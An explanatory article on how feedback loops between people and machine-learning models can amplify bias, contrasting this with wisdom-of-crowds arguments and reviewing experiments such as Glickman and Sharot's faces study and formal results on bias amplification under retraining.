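# How feedback between people and algorithms amplifies bias, and when diverse crowds cancel it

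## Bias, noise and the two opposing arguments

Many automated systems learn from human judgements. A company that wants software to screen job applicants may train a machine-learning model (a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones) on records of the people its managers have hired. If the managers erred in a consistent direction, the model can learn the error, pass it on to the people who use its recommendations, and learn it again from their decisions. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms worry that a small error might grow with each cycle. An older body of work, usually called "the wisdom of crowds", reaches the more hopeful conclusion that when many people judge the same thing separately, their mistakes tend to cancel, so the pooled judgement is more accurate than most of the individual ones.

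Both arguments begin with flawed human judgements, but they differ over what happens when someone gathers many of them. The kind of flaw explains much of that difference.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose an applicant's true ability is 60 on a scale of 100, and three panels of five interviewers each score it.

| Panel | Scores | Average score | Average miss per interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50 | 10 |
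| B | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 12 |
| C | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14 |

Panel A shows bias, which is systematic error in one direction. Its judgements are 10 points too low on average. Panel B shows noise, which is scatter with no common direction, and panel C shows both. Individual judgements in panel B are less accurate than those in panel A, but their average is exactly right. Adding a hundred similar interviewers to panel A would leave its average 10 points too low.

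Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, explain the difference between bias and noise with shots at a target. Someone who sees only the back of the target can tell how widely the shots scatter, but not how far they landed from the bull's-eye. Similarly, we can measure noise without knowing the right answer, but we need the right answer to measure bias. They cite a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. We can see that something is wrong there without knowing who deserved asylum. Panel A's scores, by contrast, look like the work of careful people. This matters when training a model, because the labels (the answers attached to the training examples, often human judgements) can agree closely and still be wrong.

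### Following one hiring tool round

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect the data or the people it later learns from. The hiring company pymetrics built a screening tool that could become part of such a loop. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

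The employer begins by choosing at least 50 people who already do the job. They play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics uses their results as examples of what to look for, and random profiles from its database for contrast. The label therefore indicates current employment more than good performance, and it reflects the employer's earlier decisions about whom to hire and keep. New applicants play the games, and the model gives each a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications score too low to be recommended. Because a position attracts about 2,400 applications, Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who aren't recommended as rejected. Managers then choose whom to interview and hire.

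The people they hire become current employees. If the employer picks some of them as examples of success when it orders a new model, the old model's choices help shape the new one. Applicants the old model screened out never had the chance to prove it wrong. These decisions can feed back into the tool only through retraining (training a model again on data gathered since its deployment) or through a new model built on such data.

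The managers in this story are humans in the loop, a term that covers anyone who labels the data, rates the outputs or makes the final decision in an automated system. A system can have humans in the loop without having a feedback loop. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, which Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a model suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy and recruiters decide whom to contact. The model learned from candidates' replies to recruiters, but Jobindex did not retrain it during the 27 months of the study, so the recruiters' decisions in that period did not feed back into it.

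The recruiters' selections were closer to gender parity than the model's suggestions, even when the recruiters had looked at those suggestions first. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.699 for the model's top suggestions, 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the suggestions and 0.854 for recruiters who looked at them and then searched further. Recruiters chose when to look, so some of the difference between the last two figures may come from the kinds of jobs involved.

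A ratio like this measures a gap between groups, which many papers on fairness call bias. Whether the gap is also bias in the sense of systematic error depends on what the right selection would have been. The Jobindex ratio uses all available CVs as its base and does not adjust for who was qualified for which job. A gap is good reason to look for a systematic error, but either can occur without the other.

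### Where a loop can act

Hiring decisions can feed back through routes other than the training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops from 24 papers by the part of the decision process that a decision later changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be judged | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and their speech drops out of its data |
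| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts its reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |

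The pymetrics loop, if it closes, is a model loop. The loop in predictive policing, where police record crime only in the places they patrol, is also a model loop. Several loops can run at once. For example, a lender's decision may change a borrower's finances and credit score, and also determine whether the lender learns if that borrower would have repaid.

Engineers call a loop reinforcing when it enlarges a disturbance and balancing when it shrinks one, and the loops in the table can do either. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends content to two groups of users. In one run the groups began at almost equal size, 496 and 504, but differed in how much the content interested them. Users left if they got no recommendation, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps the less interested group was down to 89 members. In another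 run the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loop kept supplying new, accurate records of users' clicks, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. These are toy models with chosen settings, so they cannot show how often real loops amplify or reduce bias, but they do show that feedback doesn't always make bias worse.

### The argument for amplification

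The case for worry is that a model trained on biased past judgements learns the bias as though it were a fact about the world. People then act on the model's recommendations, and their actions supply the next round of data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that where past discrimination kept women out of technical jobs, a model will treat the traits of the men who got them as signs of success and project that pattern into future hiring decisions.

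The error can also come from the choice of label, even when no prejudiced person made the judgments. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used American healthcare algorithm that was meant to find the patients who needed the most help. Its designers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need, and as a result the algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients. More cost records would not have corrected this, because they would only have made the algorithm better at predicting cost.

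The chain so far explains why a bias would persist, but not why it would grow. Bias amplification means that an output is more biased than the input it was learned from, and whether that happens depends on what each turn of the loop does to the error. If the model copies panel A's 10-point underestimate and the interviewers copy the model, the error is still 10 points after any number of turns. If each turn multiplies the error by 1.2, it reaches about 25 points after five turns; if each turn multiplies it by 0.8, it falls to about 3. Much of the dispute about amplification is over the size of that factor and whether it stays the same as the loop goes on.

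Even a bias that never grows can do more harm in a model than in one manager, because the same model judges so many people. An applicant whom one manager misjudges may do better with the next, but this is less likely when both use the same screen. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results from one position to the next, and 12 of its games were common to all positions. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the pattern of repeated rejection closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

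### The argument for crowds

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards and discarded 13 as defective or illegible, leaving 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that the median, or middle, guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.8%. He found this "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than he might have expected.

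Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the working papers and found mistakes in Galton's figures. The true median was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton gave only later in reply to a reader's letter, was exactly the true weight. About half of the competitors had missed by 35 pounds or more, but the errors cancelled because the guesses fell on both sides of the true weight, as panel B's scores did.

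One contest may not prove much. Arithmetic guarantees some of the median's success. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, which is half the crowd. The same paper objects that much of the evidence for wise crowds consists of anecdotes like this one. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the competitors were a crowd of experts. Galton thought that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, but admitted that he had no facts to test this and proposed that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

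The journalist James Surowiecki opened his book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the ox and set out four conditions that separate wise crowds from foolish ones. Diversity means that each person has some private information, or at least their own interpretation of the known facts. Independence means that people do not take their opinions from those around them. Decentralisation means that people can specialise and draw on local knowledge, and aggregation means that some method turns their separate judgements into a collective one. The Plymouth competition met all four conditions well, since butchers, farmers and others wrote their guesses on separate cards and Galton combined them.

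The method of combining estimates also matters. Galton preferred the median because an average gives "cranks" power in proportion to their "crankiness", as he put it in a passage quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of Karl Pearson's biography of him.

Statisticians use "independence" in a stricter sense, meaning that knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's. Whether errors cancel depends on this kind of independence. People who have never met can fail this test if they all learned from the same misleading source, and two employers who never speak fail it when they rely on the same model. In a 2010 Big Think interview, *Three’s a Crowd*, Surowiecki gave a related warning that the internet makes it easy for people to hear only those they agree with, and for feedback loops to reinforce the same ideas.

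The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later co-wrote *Noise*, thought the conditions were incomplete. In *Mobbed up*, his review of the book, Sunstein (2004) objected that a crowd is wise only if its members know something about the question and do not share a systematic bias. Galton's crowd could estimate the weight of an ox, but its median guess at the number of atoms in the ox would not be reliable. Sunstein used the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which concerns independent votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each of three voters has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 65% of the time, and larger groups do better still. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 35% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

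### Three meanings of diversity

Sunstein also remarked that a crowd needs "diversity of the right kind"; adding members of the Flat Earth Society to NASA's staff would not have improved its decisions. A crowd can be diverse in at least three ways. Its members may make different errors, some guessing too high and others too low, or they may differ in demographic background, such as sex, race or age, or in political view. Only diversity of errors enters directly into the arithmetic of averaging. For a given level of individual error, the crowd's error is smaller when the judgements are more widely spread.

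People often infer one of these from another, sometimes correctly. Interviewers with different lives may notice different things about an applicant, and partisans of opposite sides may err in opposite directions about a politician's record. But each inference needs its own evidence. Panel A could consist of men and women from five countries who all learned to interview from the same bad manual, and its average would still be 10 points low. Five butchers from one village might scatter their guesses evenly around the weight of an ox, and political differences among them would probably add nothing. Surowiecki made a similar distinction in the interview, saying that companies tend to hire people of similar background but that he thought it mattered more that they hire people of similar perspective.

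Even a wide spread of opinion does not guarantee an accurate average. Panel C's scores vary exactly as much as panel B's, but they centre on the wrong number.

Both arguments apply to training data. A model that learns from thousands of human labels is pooling judgements, much as Galton did with his cards. Random differences among the labellers tend to cancel out, while an error they share becomes part of the rule that the model applies to everyone. Pooling can therefore support either argument, so the question is when it removes error and when it builds error into the model.

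## An experiment that ran one turn of the loop

Whether a loop enlarges a bias depends on how much each turn multiplies it. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured the effect of a single turn in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, beginning with a task in which every answer was right or wrong. They recruited 1,401 people online for all the experiments. In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) called the result the first evidence that biased AI can amplify human biases over time.

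### People, then a network, then people

At level 1, fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face was a computer blend of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, so the experimenters knew the correct answer for every array. Each person saw 100 arrays, half of which were more sad, but participants called 53.1% of the arrays more sad, a small bias of about 3 percentage points. Their answers were also noisy, with many errors in both directions and only 63% correct.

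At level 2, Glickman and Sharot trained a convolutional neural network (a model that learns to classify images from examples) on all 5,000 of these answers. They then gave it 300 new arrays, half of which were again more sad, and it classified 65.3% as more sad. This is a bias of 15 points, compared with 3 points in the answers it was trained on.

To find out where the extra 12 points came from, they trained the same kind of network on three other sets of labels.

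| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Network's correct answers | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| True answers, 3% of them flipped | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The last three sets have the same bias. The network reproduced it when the labels were otherwise clean, multiplied it by five when the labels came from people, and called every array more sad when the labels were random. The results differed because of noise in the labels. The less the labels have to do with the faces, the more a model gains by guessing the more common label.

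The third row also shows that testing a model only for accuracy can miss its bias. The network trained on people's answers was right slightly more often than the people were, but its bias was five times as large.

At level 3, fifty new people judged 150 arrays on their own and then 300 more with the network. On each of those 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 32.7% of the time. But Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's and so could not have copied from it. Working alone, participants had called 49.9% of the arrays more sad. In their first answers on the trials with the network, they called 56.3% of the arrays more sad on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the last.

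By the last block, these people had moved about three-quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's 65.3%. So the network amplified the bias, and people then adopted part of the increase without adding to it.

Glickman and Sharot describe level 3 as an increase in people's initial bias, which is a generous reading. The newcomers leaned slightly towards "more sad" in their first block alone, at 52.2%, but this bias had gone before they started interacting with the network. The level 1 group showed the same pattern, falling from 56.7% in its first block to 51.9% afterwards. On their own, people corrected most of this bias within a few dozen trials, and the newcomers then picked up a new bias in the same direction from the network.

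### The AI's answers and the belief in AI

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. Fifty participants looked at 100 arrays, each with an answer that someone at level 1 had given, and then judged ten new arrays. They called 54.8% of the new arrays "more sad", which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate at level 1. When another fifty people worked alongside these human answers, the share of arrays they themselves called "more sad" hardly changed, from 50.6% at baseline to 51.5%.

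Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the first of these results isn't surprising. The people in the middle of the chain probably had the same slight bias as the people they learned from, so there was no reason for their bias to change. Other chains of people do amplify bias. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues found that passing judgements through a social network strengthened people's tendency to favour the answer that suited them.

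The second result has two possible explanations. The human answers were much less biased than the network's, so there was less bias to learn, and people may also take a machine more seriously than a stranger. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot showed fifty more people the network's answers but said they came from a person, and showed another fifty human answers but said they came from an AI.

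| Real source | What participants believed | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Whether people switched their answers depended mostly on what they believed the source was. They switched about 32% of the time when they thought it was an AI, whether or not it was one. The bias in their next answers depended more on the real source, and people learned more bias from the network even when they thought it was human. Both the real source and people's belief about it made the bias grow more over time, but only the real source had a significant effect on its average size.

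In the third row of the table, people who mistook human answers for an AI's reached 54.6% in their last block, almost exactly the 54.8% in the answers they had been shown. Trust in AI seems to have helped a small bias spread without making it bigger. On this evidence, a hiring manager who defers to software will absorb its bias faster, but the size of that bias depends on the software.

### Bias spread and noise did not

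The faces experiment cannot show whether people learn any error they see often enough or only errors that lean in one direction. A second experiment tested this with 120 participants, who watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. After a round alone, they worked with three algorithms that the experimenters had programmed by hand. The accurate algorithm always gave the true percentage, while the biased one's answers were 25 points too high on average. The noisy one was also wrong by about 25 points on average, but it was too low as often as it was too high.

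On each trial, people gave their own estimate and then decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's response only afterward, so they had to judge the algorithm by its record.

The biased algorithm increased participants' average error to the right from 0.6 points when they worked alone to 2.7. With the noisy algorithm, the average was 1.2, not significantly different from the baseline. The two algorithms were equally inaccurate, but only the one whose errors had a common direction caused a lasting shift in people's judgements. The crowd at Plymouth also benefited from errors that had no common direction and so tended to cancel out.

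People took on about 2 points of the algorithm's 25-point bias, far less than in the faces task. A separate group of 50 worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias grew by about one point per block, reaching an average of 5 points. Five blocks are too few to show where that growth would stop.

The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In another group of 50, who saw only this algorithm for five blocks, the average error fell by 3.6 points. Because people gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, they must have learned something about judging dots. People can pick up accuracy from an algorithm by the same process that passes on bias, so a loop with a good model can reduce error.

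Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced them equally and concluded that people underestimate the effect of a biased algorithm. This is their weakest inference. It requires putting a change in bias and a change in accuracy on a common scale. One of their two methods divides each person's change in bias by a baseline bias that was close to zero for the group. They also found only that the two influences did not differ significantly, which does not show that they were equal. A safer conclusion is that people reported little influence from an algorithm that had measurably shifted their estimates.

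### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial product that makes pictures from written descriptions. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of such jobs.

Fifty participants looked at sets of six faces, with one White, one Asian and one Black person of each sex, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Across 100 trials, they chose the White man 32.4% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They then saw 100 screens of three AI-generated images of managers, each screen for a second and a half, and repeated the task. Their choice of the White man rose to 38.2%. In a control group of fifty who saw fractal patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was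 statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1 to 13 percentage points.

The comparison with fractals rules out the possibility that people simply drift towards White men when they do the task twice. It doesn't rule out that participants guessed the purpose of the study after a hundred screens of mostly White male managers, or show what effect a fairer set of pictures would have had. An earlier experiment on image searches, which the World Economic Forum (2022) described, did test a fairer set. Participants who had first guessed that unfamiliar professions were mostly male reversed their guesses after seeing search results with roughly equal numbers of men and women. People apparently learn from the mix of faces they see, whether it reinforces or counters a stereotype. The technology news site DIGIT reported a similar finding about age from a study co-authored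 by Solène Delecourt, in which people who viewed pictures of occupations online often absorbed the age stereotypes in them.

Written advice can also increase or reverse bias, but it may do the first more effectively. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people in four experiments to choose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Alone, participants chose somewhat stereotyped traits for men and women. Stereotyped recommendations increased this bias, and counter-stereotyped ones reversed it. But in the second experiment, people's choices reflected 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice and only 29% of the bias in the counter-stereotyped advice, although the two were equally strong. If that asymmetry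 is common, feedback loops will pass on errors people are already inclined to make more easily than they pass on corrections. However, Allan and colleagues measured choices while the advice was on the screen, so some participants may have followed it without learning anything.

### After the AI is gone

Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that they did not test how long the acquired bias lasts. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) have since tested what people do once the AI is switched off, in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*. They asked 86 medical students to make a fictional diagnosis based on which of two colours of cell was more common in a picture. Half of the students had help from a simulated AI that was wrong about every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about all the others. On the 40/60 samples, these students made errors 35% of the time, against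 1% for students working alone. After the AI was removed, they still made errors on 26% of such samples, while the other group stayed at 1%. The students who had used the AI also extended the mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, giving 76% of them the label that matched the AI's bias, compared with 39% in the control group.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* had found the same result in the general public, using the same kind of task. The result also held in three preregistered experiments, where the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. In these experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants in advance that the AI could be wrong. Warned participants copied fewer errors, but in the third experiment they still made more errors than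 people who had never had the AI's help.

It is less clear how quickly the bias fades. In the first of these experiments, unwarned students' error rate on the critical samples fell from 29% with the AI to 19% without it. In the second, the rate fell only from 35% to 31% in the group whose AI gave false positives and stayed at 24% in the group whose AI gave false negatives. About 82% of the unwarned participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making errors, so noticing was not enough to protect them. Sessions in the second experiment took about 14 minutes, so the bias outlasted the advice by some minutes, but a loop that runs through retraining would need it to last for weeks or months.

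In all of these follow-ups, the researchers built the errors into the AI themselves, so the studies confirm that bias passes from machine to person but don't test whether it passes from person to machine. No other group appears to have repeated the three-level design with the faces. Collins argues in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that this lack of replication is normal for the field, because an experiment that needs its own algorithm or interface costs too much to copy. Glickman and Sharot did repeat parts of the work themselves. They got similar results on the faces using a network with a different architecture, and a second version of their Stable Diffusion experiment replicated the first.

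### From one turn to a snowball

In their abstract, Glickman and Sharot describe "a snowball effect where small errors in judgement escalate into much larger ones". Showing that effect would take more than one turn of the loop, and they ran only one. They never retrained the network on the answers of the level 3 participants or had another group of people work with a second network. The other two experiments cover even less of the loop, since nobody trained the dot algorithms or Stable Diffusion on participants' answers. Elsewhere in the paper, Glickman and Sharot write more cautiously that a bias "has the potential to amplify".

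Later writers have dropped the caution. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased outputs shape human decisions, the results enter the next model's training data, and biases "thus compound across generations". There is evidence for separate links in this chain, some of it from newer systems. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o and other language models were more biased than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. But evidence for each link does not show whether the bias is larger or smaller after the whole chain has run twice.

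The faces experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the first turn amplified bias. People at level 1 had a bias of 3.1 points, while those at level 3 averaged 6.3 points overall and 11.4 in the last block. The turn therefore multiplied the bias by about 2, or by 3.7 if the last block better shows where people would settle. Neither factor could stay constant for long, because the bias can't exceed 50 points, at which people would call every face array sad. At 3.7 per turn, it would reach 42 points after the second turn and pass 150 after the third.

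The factor may well change long before that limit. People recovered from their own slight bias when they worked alone, and a second generation of labellers might do the same if some time passed between using the network and labelling new data. Real training sets would also mix these labellers' answers with those of people who had never seen the network. But a company might well train on people's final answers, given after they had seen the network's reply and often adopted it. Those answers would probably be closer to the network's bias than the first answers that Glickman and Sharot measured.

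Experiments that do run for several generations have mostly looked at outcomes other than bias. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people learned a task from those before them in a chain, and some chains began with a machine's solution. These chains still earned more in the fourth generation after the machine, so a machine's useful discovery can survive several handovers between people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two 2026 experiments that put people and AI in the same network. When Shiiku and colleagues had networks revise stories, those made up only of AI lost diversity, while mixed ones kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Gaubert and colleagues found preliminary signs that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. Neither outcome is bias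 in the sense of systematic error, but both count against the assumption that adding AI to a chain of people always pushes it further in one direction.

For the faces, the result of a second turn would depend largely on the noise in the labels, which Glickman and Sharot varied only at level 2. If people who had worked with the network became more consistent as well as more biased, the next network trained on their labels would be less likely to exaggerate their bias. If their answers stayed as scattered as those at level 1, the next network could exaggerate the bias again, starting from 6 or 11 points instead of 3.

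## Why models exaggerate their labels, and what retraining adds

The network that turned a 53% lean towards "sad" into 65% could have done so without any fault in its training. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) is usually trained to be as accurate as possible on each case, and it gets the most cases right by always giving the likelier answer.

Glickman and Sharot's random labels, 53% of them "sad", are the extreme case. Answering "sad" at random 53% of the time would match 50.2% of those labels. Their network learned to answer "sad" every time, which matches 53%.

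Real labels carry some information. Suppose the sadness of an array, s, follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1), so half of the arrays are truly sad, with s above 0. People call an array "sad" with probability Φ(ks + b), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, k measures how closely their answers follow the faces, and b is their lean towards "sad". They therefore label Φ(b/√(1+k²)) of all arrays "sad". The most accurate classifier answers "sad" whenever that is the likelier label, which happens when ks + b is above 0, so it calls Φ(b/k) of them "sad". Because k is smaller than √(1+k²), the classifier's share is further from 50% than the labels' share whenever b is not 0.

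| k | Labels that are correct | Labels that are "sad" | Best classifier's "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 53% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 53% | 58% |
| 1 | 75% | 53% | 54% |
| 3 | 90% | 53% | 53.2% |

People in this example draw the line between happy and sad in slightly the wrong place. When k is 0.4, someone who applied that line without random errors would call 58% of the arrays sad. Random errors change answers in both directions, but more arrays lie on the sad side, so more answers change from "sad" to "happy" and the share called sad falls to 53%. The classifier averages out these errors but keeps the misplaced line. A majority vote of many such people on each array would also give 58%. So the exaggeration comes partly from pooling, which also makes crowds accurate, and more labels of the same kind won't remove it.

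For small biases, the multiplier is about √(1+k²)/k, which is 2.7 when k is 0.4 and 1.05 when k is 3. With labels as accurate as those in the faces experiment, the formula gives about 58% "sad" answers, less than the network's 65%. A network probably picks up only part of the signal from the pixels, which lowers its effective k. If what it picks up has a correlation of 0.5 with the true signal, the formula gives 65% "sad" answers and 65% accuracy, close to the real network's accuracy of 66%.

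In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues proved a similar result for when the correct answers are unevenly split between categories. If three-quarters of cases belong to one category and the evidence barely separates it from the other, the most accurate classifier picks the larger category almost every time. They call this excess unavoidable because any correction makes the classifier less accurate.

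Leino and colleagues also found a kind of bias amplification that developers can avoid. When training data are scarce, gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors) gives too much weight to weak clues. If most of the weak clues point to one category, the model predicts that category too often, even when the labels are split evenly. More training data reduce this bias, as does removing the weak clues. In a network that classified people in photographs as "attractive" or not, removing them eliminated 95% of the bias in the predictions.

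The same reasoning applies to gaps between groups. If a firm's managers accepted 55% of men and 45% of women, and a hiring model has no useful information about applicants except their sex, it will predict the managers' decisions most accurately by accepting every man and rejecting every woman. This widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

### What researchers have measured

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, looked for this effect in a model that identified the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking pictures it trained on and in 84% of its predictions for new ones. They defined amplification as the favoured gender's share in the predictions minus its share in the training data. It averaged 5 percentage points over 212 activities, and 3.6 points over 66 kinds of object in a second collection. Activities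 with one gender in at least 70% of the pictures averaged 7.2 points. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

Much of the effect in the second collection came from the cut-off at which the model turned a probability into an answer. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) noticed that the model answered "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, while men appeared in 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off until the two shares matched, average amplification on the test pictures fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which pushed the predictions for each object towards the training proportions, had reduced it only to 0.021.

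Wang and Russakovsky also showed that the 2017 measure mixes two kinds of error. By that measure, the model had strengthened the link between men and keyboards. In fact it found keyboards too rarely in pictures of men (0.20% of them, against a true 0.32%), but it answered "man" too often for pictures with keyboards (78%, against 70%). The keyboard was distorting the guess about gender. To separate the two directions, they proposed a measure that, for the effect of a group A on a prediction T, starts from

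P(model predicts T, given A) − P(T is true, given A).

The measure flips the sign wherever the group and the label occur together less often than expected by chance, then averages over all pairs. A positive result means amplification, zero means the model matches its data, and a negative result means the model dampens the bias. *DPA* (2024), a later measure, keeps the same two directions.

A model can score zero on bias amplification and still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky tested COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, but the tool wrongly rated people as high-risk at very different rates in the two racial groups they compared. They also warn that equally accurate models can differ a good deal in amplification only because their training started from different random numbers. Of 48 recent fairness papers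 they checked, 25 gave a fairness result without error bars.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested when amplification occurs by adding a bias of known size to standard image collections. They inverted some images, treated "inverted" and "not inverted" as two groups, and made one group more common among the positive examples. Without this added bias, there was no amplification. Amplification generally grew with the bias, until the bias was so large that there was little room left to amplify it. It was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to recognize inversion but not yet the objects.

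In another test, Hall and colleagues blended two pictures, one showing the group and the other the category the model had to name. Networks amplified the bias when the group was easier to recognise and dampened it when the category was easier. This fits the formula, since a correlated clue improves a model's guesses more when its signal about the right answer is weak. The result also suggests that amplification is likely with photographs of people, because a person's sex is often easier to recognise than what they are doing. All of these tests used two categories and two groups, and Hall and colleagues caution that language models may behave differently.

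Many studies find language models more biased than people, and *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites several of them as evidence that the models amplify bias. Comparing models with human participants can't show amplification by itself, because those participants did not write the training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) more relevantly compares a medical language model with its training corpus. It reports that 65.6% of the model's associations with patient groups contradicted the corpus, rising to 80% for Black patients. The paper treats this as amplification, but an association that contradicts the corpus may be a new bias rather than an exaggeration of an existing one.

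Language models also copy biases from the text they are given. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model, that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value. Both models then favoured that currency too, though less strongly when this cost them money. They even adopted loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, from scientific papers that described it as a bias.

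### Training again on the model's own answers

An ideal classifier exaggerates the bias in its labels only once, so the multiplier does not apply again at every retraining. The first classifier makes no random slips, so it labels every array on one side of the misplaced line "sad" and every array on the other side "happy." A second classifier trained on those answers learns the same line and also answers "sad" 58% of the time. Adding fresh labels from the original people changes nothing, because their answers switch from mostly "happy" to mostly "sad" at that same line. If the bias keeps growing after the first round, either the models are making new errors in each round or the people are changing.

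Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much the models' errors can add up. In their set-up, the training set gains m new cases with human labels in each round and k new cases with the current model's labels. (This k is a number of cases and has nothing to do with the k in the formula above.) The developers then retrain on everything gathered so far. Let δ be the largest difference between a model's bias and the bias of the data it has just trained on. Total amplification, after any number of rounds, is then at most

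((m + k)/m) × δ.

With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, and δ at 0.02, the model's excess bias can reach at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. In the long run, four-fifths of the training data contain this excess. If the model's excess has reached 10 points, the training data have an average excess of 8, and the next model can add at most 2, which brings it back to 10. The excess has no limit if people add no new labels.

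This result assumes that the human labels don't change over time. That assumption would fail for the people who worked with Glickman and Sharot's network, because their own first answers drifted towards its bias. The value of δ also has to hold for any mix of labels the loop might produce, but Taori and Hashimoto could only estimate it from the first model in each experiment.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in healthcare that contain no clue to whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of them are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives its most likely answer will label every new photograph "nurse", and if there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share of nurses in the data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples, picking each answer at random with the probability it has learned, will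 label two-thirds of the new ones "nurse" and leave the share unchanged. The sampling model is less accurate, matching the labels only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that always answers "nurse".
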